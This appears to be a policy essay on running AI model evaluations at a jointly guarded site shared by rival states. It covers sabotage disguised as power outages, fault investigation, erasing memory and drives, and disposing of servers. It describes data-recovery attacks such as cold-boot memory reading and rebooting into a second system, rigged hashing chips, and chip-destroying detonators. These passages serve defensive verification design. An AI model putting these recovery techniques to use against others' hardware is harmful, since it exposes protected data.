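Repeated outages would soon strain the agreement. An owner state waiting to release its model might suspect the examining state of using the host to hold back a competitor, while the examining state might suspect the owner of avoiding a bad result. If the owner lost patience, it could release the model untested and blame the power company. The examining state would then have little reason to submit its own models on time.

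A local authority can also cut off a site openly and for a long time. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended the water supply to a data centre for 12 months. A host government that wanted something from the two states could let local officials do the same and claim it had no power to overrule them.

### Power and cooling under joint guard

The two states can prevent many of these problems by moving the last stage of the power and cooling systems into the guarded zone. One suitable type of power supply converts the mains current to direct current and then generates new alternating current, which keeps most disturbances away from the servers. Running the whole test on batteries would keep out the remaining disturbances and also prevent the power cable from leaking information.

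The states can also store cooling. Two servers give off 100 kilowatt-hours of heat during a five-hour test. About 4.3 cubic metres of water can absorb that much while warming by 20°C, so a tank of cold water could keep the servers cool for the whole test even if the host switched off its chillers. For an outage lasting weeks, the states would need their own generator and cooling equipment, or another site.

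Each state should also have its own meters for voltage and temperature on both sides of the jointly guarded power supply. A disturbance that appears first on the host's side came from the building or the grid, while one that appears only on the servers' side came from inside the guarded zone. The states can't rely on the processors' own readings, because Chen and colleagues found that those on Intel chips are too slow to catch very short disturbances. Both states should read the meters together, in the room and after the test, because a detailed power record can reveal secrets.

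Both states can sign a plan before the test that fixes the number of runs, the order of the questions and the settings for any random choices, so that nobody can choose the best run. Under this plan, every run that starts counts. After an interruption, the server repeats the run with the same settings and should give the same answers. If it can't reproduce them exactly, it should keep the grades it has already recorded and continue with the next question, so that nobody gets a second attempt at questions already graded.

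Repeating a computation on another machine helps expose wrong answers. Chen and colleagues recommend on their project's website that people who distrust their cloud provider run computations redundantly. In the team's experience, the same fault is very unlikely to happen twice in nearby instructions. The three cross-checked computers already provide this protection, but each should have its own power supply so that one failure doesn't stop all three.

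### When sabotage looks like an accident

Meters can show where a disturbance began, but often not whether somebody caused it deliberately. The servers themselves may have caused it. Song and colleagues explain that AI chips can change their power demand very quickly, and that interactions between converters and the equipment they supply can make the power oscillate throughout a facility.

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives two other innocent causes of a mismatch: a cosmic ray that flips a bit, and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. The draft cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute over ambiguous technical evidence.

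The agreed limit on failures therefore has to allow for accidental ones. Cankaya wants the two states to test the system beforehand to find its typical false alarms and their causes. If 150 practice runs with a public model finish without a failure, the states can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of runs fail by accident. At five hours each, the practice runs would take about a month. Delta's failure rates are only a rough substitute, because the study covers several types of hardware and Delta's H100 chips were not yet in full operation. A state that plans to cheat may cause faults during the practice runs to get a higher limit.

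Suppose 2 per cent of runs fail by accident and the site runs 50 tests a year. More than three accidental failures would then occur in only about 2 per cent of years, so three would be a reasonable limit. But a cheat could stay below it by causing one or two failures in a year with few accidental ones. The states should therefore design the test so that three deliberate failures do little harm.

A pattern over several years would be better evidence than a single fault. If about half of all tests go badly for the owner state, the probability that ten interruptions in a row would all affect those tests by chance is about one in a thousand. Such a pattern would still not prove that the owner was responsible, because the examining state could have caused the interruptions to discredit the owner.

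In the investigation that Cankaya proposes, the states would disclose more at each stage until they reach a verdict. The draft leaves the details open, but the steps could be:

1. The guards check the seals and keep everyone away from the servers. Both states compare their meter readings and ask the host and the grid operator for their records.
2. If the cause is clear and innocent, the states count the failure against the allowance and repeat the test.
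3. If it isn't clear, they withdraw the affected server and run the public model on it at the same temperature and supply voltage, to see if the fault happens again.
4. If they still have no explanation, experts from both states take the server apart once it no longer holds any secrets.
5. If the experts can't agree by a fixed date, the states replace the suspect equipment and hold the next test at another site, without deciding who was to blame.

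Under step 5, the states give up Cankaya's aim of always reaching a verdict. This is probably necessary, because a competent saboteur would choose a fault that has an innocent explanation, and the states can't leave a model untested until one of them admits sabotage.

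## Erasing, keeping or destroying the hardware after the test

Both states must believe that a suspect server no longer holds any secrets before they use it for another test, let it leave the building or let experts take it apart. They can check fairly quickly that the server has overwritten nearly all its working memory. Solid-state drives and small firmware chips are much harder to check, so it may be safer to destroy those parts and keep the rest.

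### Where traces remain

During a test, the decrypted weights and the questions are mostly in the memory of the AI chips and the server's main memory, but fragments can end up in several other places.

| Place | What may remain | What the states can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips' memory and main memory | Weights, questions and keys | Overwrite it, then leave the power off |
| Solid-state drives | Questions, encrypted weights, temporary files | Destroy the drives |
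| Firmware chips | Anything that altered firmware has saved | Read and compare them, or replace them |
| Logs and crash reports | Timings, error messages, pieces of memory | Keep only an agreed log, inside the room |
| Network cards and switches | Recently transmitted data | Treat them like servers |
| Meters, cameras and radio detectors | Recordings of emanations or screens | Keep them at the site, or remove their memory |

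A firmware chip with 32 megabytes of storage could hold six copies of all 5,000 questions, or a million decryption keys. The instruments need as much care as the servers, because a state that took a radio detector home could spend years analysing its recordings.

### What the American guidelines take for granted

The usual reference is Special Publication 800-88 from NIST, the US standards institute, which published the second revision in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, distinguish three methods of sanitization, or making data unrecoverable:

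- *Clear* means overwriting every location that a user can address. It protects against people who read the device in the ordinary way.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
- *Destroy* gives the same protection and ruins the device.

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a hostile state has such a laboratory, so two rivals would need at least a purge.

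Clearing is particularly unreliable for solid-state drives, which have spare cells and spread data around to reduce wear. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of cells but lets the user write to only 900. After the user overwrites all 900, the other 124 gigabytes could still contain old data, enough for about an eighth of the 1-terabyte model.

According to SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from a storage industry association, modern drives have a "Sanitize" command that can also overwrite the hidden locations. The user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* mentions new guidance on establishing that trust, but leaves most technical details to an industry standard and the National Security Agency.

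The fastest kind of purge is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to a drive that holds only encrypted data and makes the data unreadable in a fraction of a second. This works only if no other copy of the key exists. In a test, the owner state may still have the key at home, or a thief may have leaked it from the room, so a disk of encrypted weights is still dangerous after the server erases its copy of the key.

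The guidelines are also written for an organization that can trust its staff. To verify a purge, employees check that the tool finished without errors and sign their names on a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to sample the drive's contents afterwards unless the organization requires it. They also count a drive as under the organization's control while an outside company repairs it, if the contract protects the data. These rules would not satisfy a state whose rival employs the technician, writes the tool and signs the certificate. Both teams would have to watch each step and check the result with their own equipment.

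Destruction can fail as well. Shooting a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding or pulverizing anything but the least sensitive media, because media now store data more densely and are made of harder materials. Two states would do better to melt the drives or burn them to ash.

### Data that outlast the power supply

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away once the power is off. In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and his colleagues showed that the charge lasts longer than many people had assumed. At normal temperatures, the data in their computers faded within seconds or minutes. When they cooled the memory to about −50°C with spray cans, fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. With liquid nitrogen, 0.17 per cent had changed after an hour.

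Today's servers use newer memory, so these rates may not apply to them. An enclave's encryption also makes a stolen memory module much less useful, and a thief would have to take or restart the whole chip to reach an H100's built-in memory. The two states can still easily reduce the risk by leaving the servers off at room temperature for several hours, with both teams of guards present.

Restarting a server is easier than stealing hardware. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe against RAM attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who starts a second operating system to copy whatever the first one left in memory. This can work after a direct restart, or after a power-off if the first system did not shut down properly. A program called ram-wipe is meant to erase the memory at shutdown, but it can't help if the host suddenly cuts the power. The guards should therefore control what a server may start from, even after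 an outage.

It's also hard to confirm what an AI chip does with old data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how Nvidia's protection works from experiments and incomplete documents, because the only open-source component is a driver module.

Data can also leave a trace by ageing the transistors that hold it. A transistor that stays in the same state for a long time changes slightly, which can affect its speed. In 2023, Colin Drewes and his colleagues used such changes to recover data that an earlier user had removed from programmable chips in Amazon's cloud, but they needed to know the physical layout of that user's design. No published experiment appears to have recovered a large model's weights this way, and a five-hour test leaves little time for an imprint to form. A key that stays in the same circuit for a year is more exposed, so the rival states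 should change long-lived keys regularly.

### Proving that the memory is full

A state can use a proof of secure erasure to check that a server's memory has been erased, without trusting the server's software. The state makes the server fill its memory with data that can't be compressed, then requests random pieces of it. The server can only answer every request if it has stored all the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

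The filling can arrive over a cable, or the server can calculate it from a short random number. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, chose the second method because transmission takes too long. At 400 gigabits a second, a large rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would need two to three hours. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how Amodo's version works:

1. The server starts a minimal operating system, so that as little memory as possible escapes the wipe.
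2. The examiner sends a random starting number, which the server uses to calculate a label for each memory location *n*: L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ)). H is a hash function, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier points in the calculation, and ‖ means joining the pieces together.
3. The server overwrites its memory with the labels.
4. The examiner asks for the labels at random locations, sets a deadline for each answer, and compares the answers with its own calculation.

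The deadline stops the server from discarding labels and recalculating them on request. In Amodo's tests, the processor could calculate about 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within the assumed deadline of one millisecond. Recalculating any label the examiner may ask for takes at least 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 milliseconds. A rigged chip with a faster hidden hashing circuit could recalculate a label in time. At a small site the examiner's device can be next to the server, so the states could set a much shorter deadline.

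Making the labels hard to recalculate also slows the wipe. Filling 130 gibibytes in one large calculation would have taken about 61 hours, because the server has to compute over 2,000 times as many labels as it stores. Amodo split the memory into smaller sections to speed this up. After correcting an earlier error, samdorey estimates that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding drives. The estimate is based on tests with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H200. It agrees with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, where Cankaya expects tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod (up to a few hundred AI chips) and hours for its drives.

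Filling a drive to overwrite its old data is slow because drives can't sustain their advertised speed. Amodo's 1-terabyte drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and took about 1 hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about a day. Even after a drive is full, its spare cells may still contain old data.

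Evidence from other hardware is limited. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared several erasure methods designed for small connected devices. It found them feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and no method was best under all conditions. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies timed workloads that fill an AI chip's memory when neither the chip nor its server can be trusted, but does not propose a finished protocol.

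### What a successful wipe can miss

Random requests quickly expose a server that has kept a lot of data. If it has kept old data in 1 per cent of a terabyte of memory, 300 requests will reveal this 95 per cent of the time. If it has kept only the 5 megabytes of questions, a similar chance of finding them takes about 600,000 requests, or ten minutes at one millisecond each. A decryption key replaces only one label among 31 billion, so finding it with similar probability would take almost a year of requests.

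A key could also survive outside the tested area. Amodo expects to leave up to 1 gibibyte unwiped for the operating system and drivers, enough room for about 33 million keys or 200 copies of the questions. The wipe is therefore good evidence that nearly all the weights are gone, but weak evidence that the smaller secrets are.

The server could also move its old data to another machine and fetch it back after the wipe. Connected machines must therefore be wiped at the same time or disconnected. Cankaya calculates that fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with less than 0.2 microseconds from local memory. But nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect the difference. With only two servers, the guards can simply unplug the cables.

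The wipe also needs protection against leaks. A rigged server could answer a request with part of the model instead of the correct label. The device that sends the requests should therefore be inside the shielded room, and only a pass or fail result should leave it.

### When one state wants proof and the other wants ashes

A state that has just exposed its best model may want the servers destroyed right after the test. The examining state would rather keep them in case it later doubts a passing score. Either state could regret destroying them early, and a state that cheated would benefit most because the evidence would be gone. If the owner's model later turned up in the rival's hands, or had failed the test unfairly, the owner would want to search the servers for an implant.

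The states can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the hardware and erasing the data. If a score is disputed, they can repeat the test with the same weights, questions and settings, even on a different server. The examining state still has its questions, and the owner can bring the model back. The states can then compare the model file's hash with the one recorded before the first test to check that the file is the same.

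Cankaya argues that an exact repetition doesn't need the same type of chip if the right records of the original run are available. So far Cankaya has demonstrated this only on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with software not built for speed. A site with 98 other servers of the same type could avoid the problem.

The states could also adapt the hashed records from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* and keep a single hash of all 5,000 answers. They should not record a separate hash for each answer, because the owner could run guessed questions through its own model and see which hashes matched. The combined hash is 32 bytes, the same size as a decryption key, so it should either stay in a safe with two locks or leave the room only if all three cross-checking computers agree on it.

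The agreement would also need a deadline for complaints, perhaps 90 days. If the owner refused to bring its model back in that time, the model would lose its approval. If the examining state refused to bring its questions, the original result would stand.

A repeated test can't show whether somebody tampered with the first server. Experts need the chips and circuit boards to check that, and they should compare the firmware with the agreed copy before anyone erases it. The states would still lose evidence of malicious software that existed only in memory, but they probably have to accept this because the same memory contains the weights.

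### Four ways to dispose of the servers

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and the site runs 50 tests a year, each on two servers.

| Option | Cost of servers | What experts can examine later | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint destruction after every test | $30 million a year | Records and a repeated test | Somebody copied a secret beforehand |
| A year in sealed storage, then reuse | $30 million once, for 100 extra servers | The hardware as the test left it | A break-in at the store |
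| Reuse within the site | Little until the servers wear out | The hardware, apart from replaced parts | A small secret survives into another test |
| Return to one state | None for that state | Whatever that state permits | Its laboratory can search for traces |

Returning a used server to either state is the worst choice, because that state would have unlimited time alone with it. Destroying the servers after every test would use up the site's stock of 100 in a year. It would also force the states to constantly certify new servers, each of which could contain an implant.

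Combining erasure, storage and destruction would be cheaper and safer. The same two servers could run every test for a year, with their memory wiped after each one. They would have no internal drives and would boot over a cable from a machine in the same room, as Amodo's test computer did. After every test, the states would melt the disks that carried in the weights and questions. At the end of the year, they would seal both servers in storage for another year, then jointly destroy them. The servers would cost $600,000 a year, and the disks and guards would be extra. The states could store the servers for longer, but each extra year would give an attacker more time, and the evidence becomes less useful as newer models replace the old ones.

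Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each side's inspectors watched the other. The owner could first remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, so inspectors could confirm that the missile was destroyed without learning its most sensitive secrets. The most sensitive part of a server is its data, and inspectors who watch the chips melt can't tell whether somebody has already copied the model.

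If the host tried to seize the site, there would be no time to use a furnace. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposed destroying AI chips with oil-industry detonators, which cost about $9 each. Detonators for the two servers' 16 chips would cost about $144. The speakers report that the explosion irreversibly damages the hardware, but this doesn't rule out a laboratory recovering something from the fragments. Explosives would also endanger the guards, and a state that had tampered with a chip could set them off to destroy the evidence.
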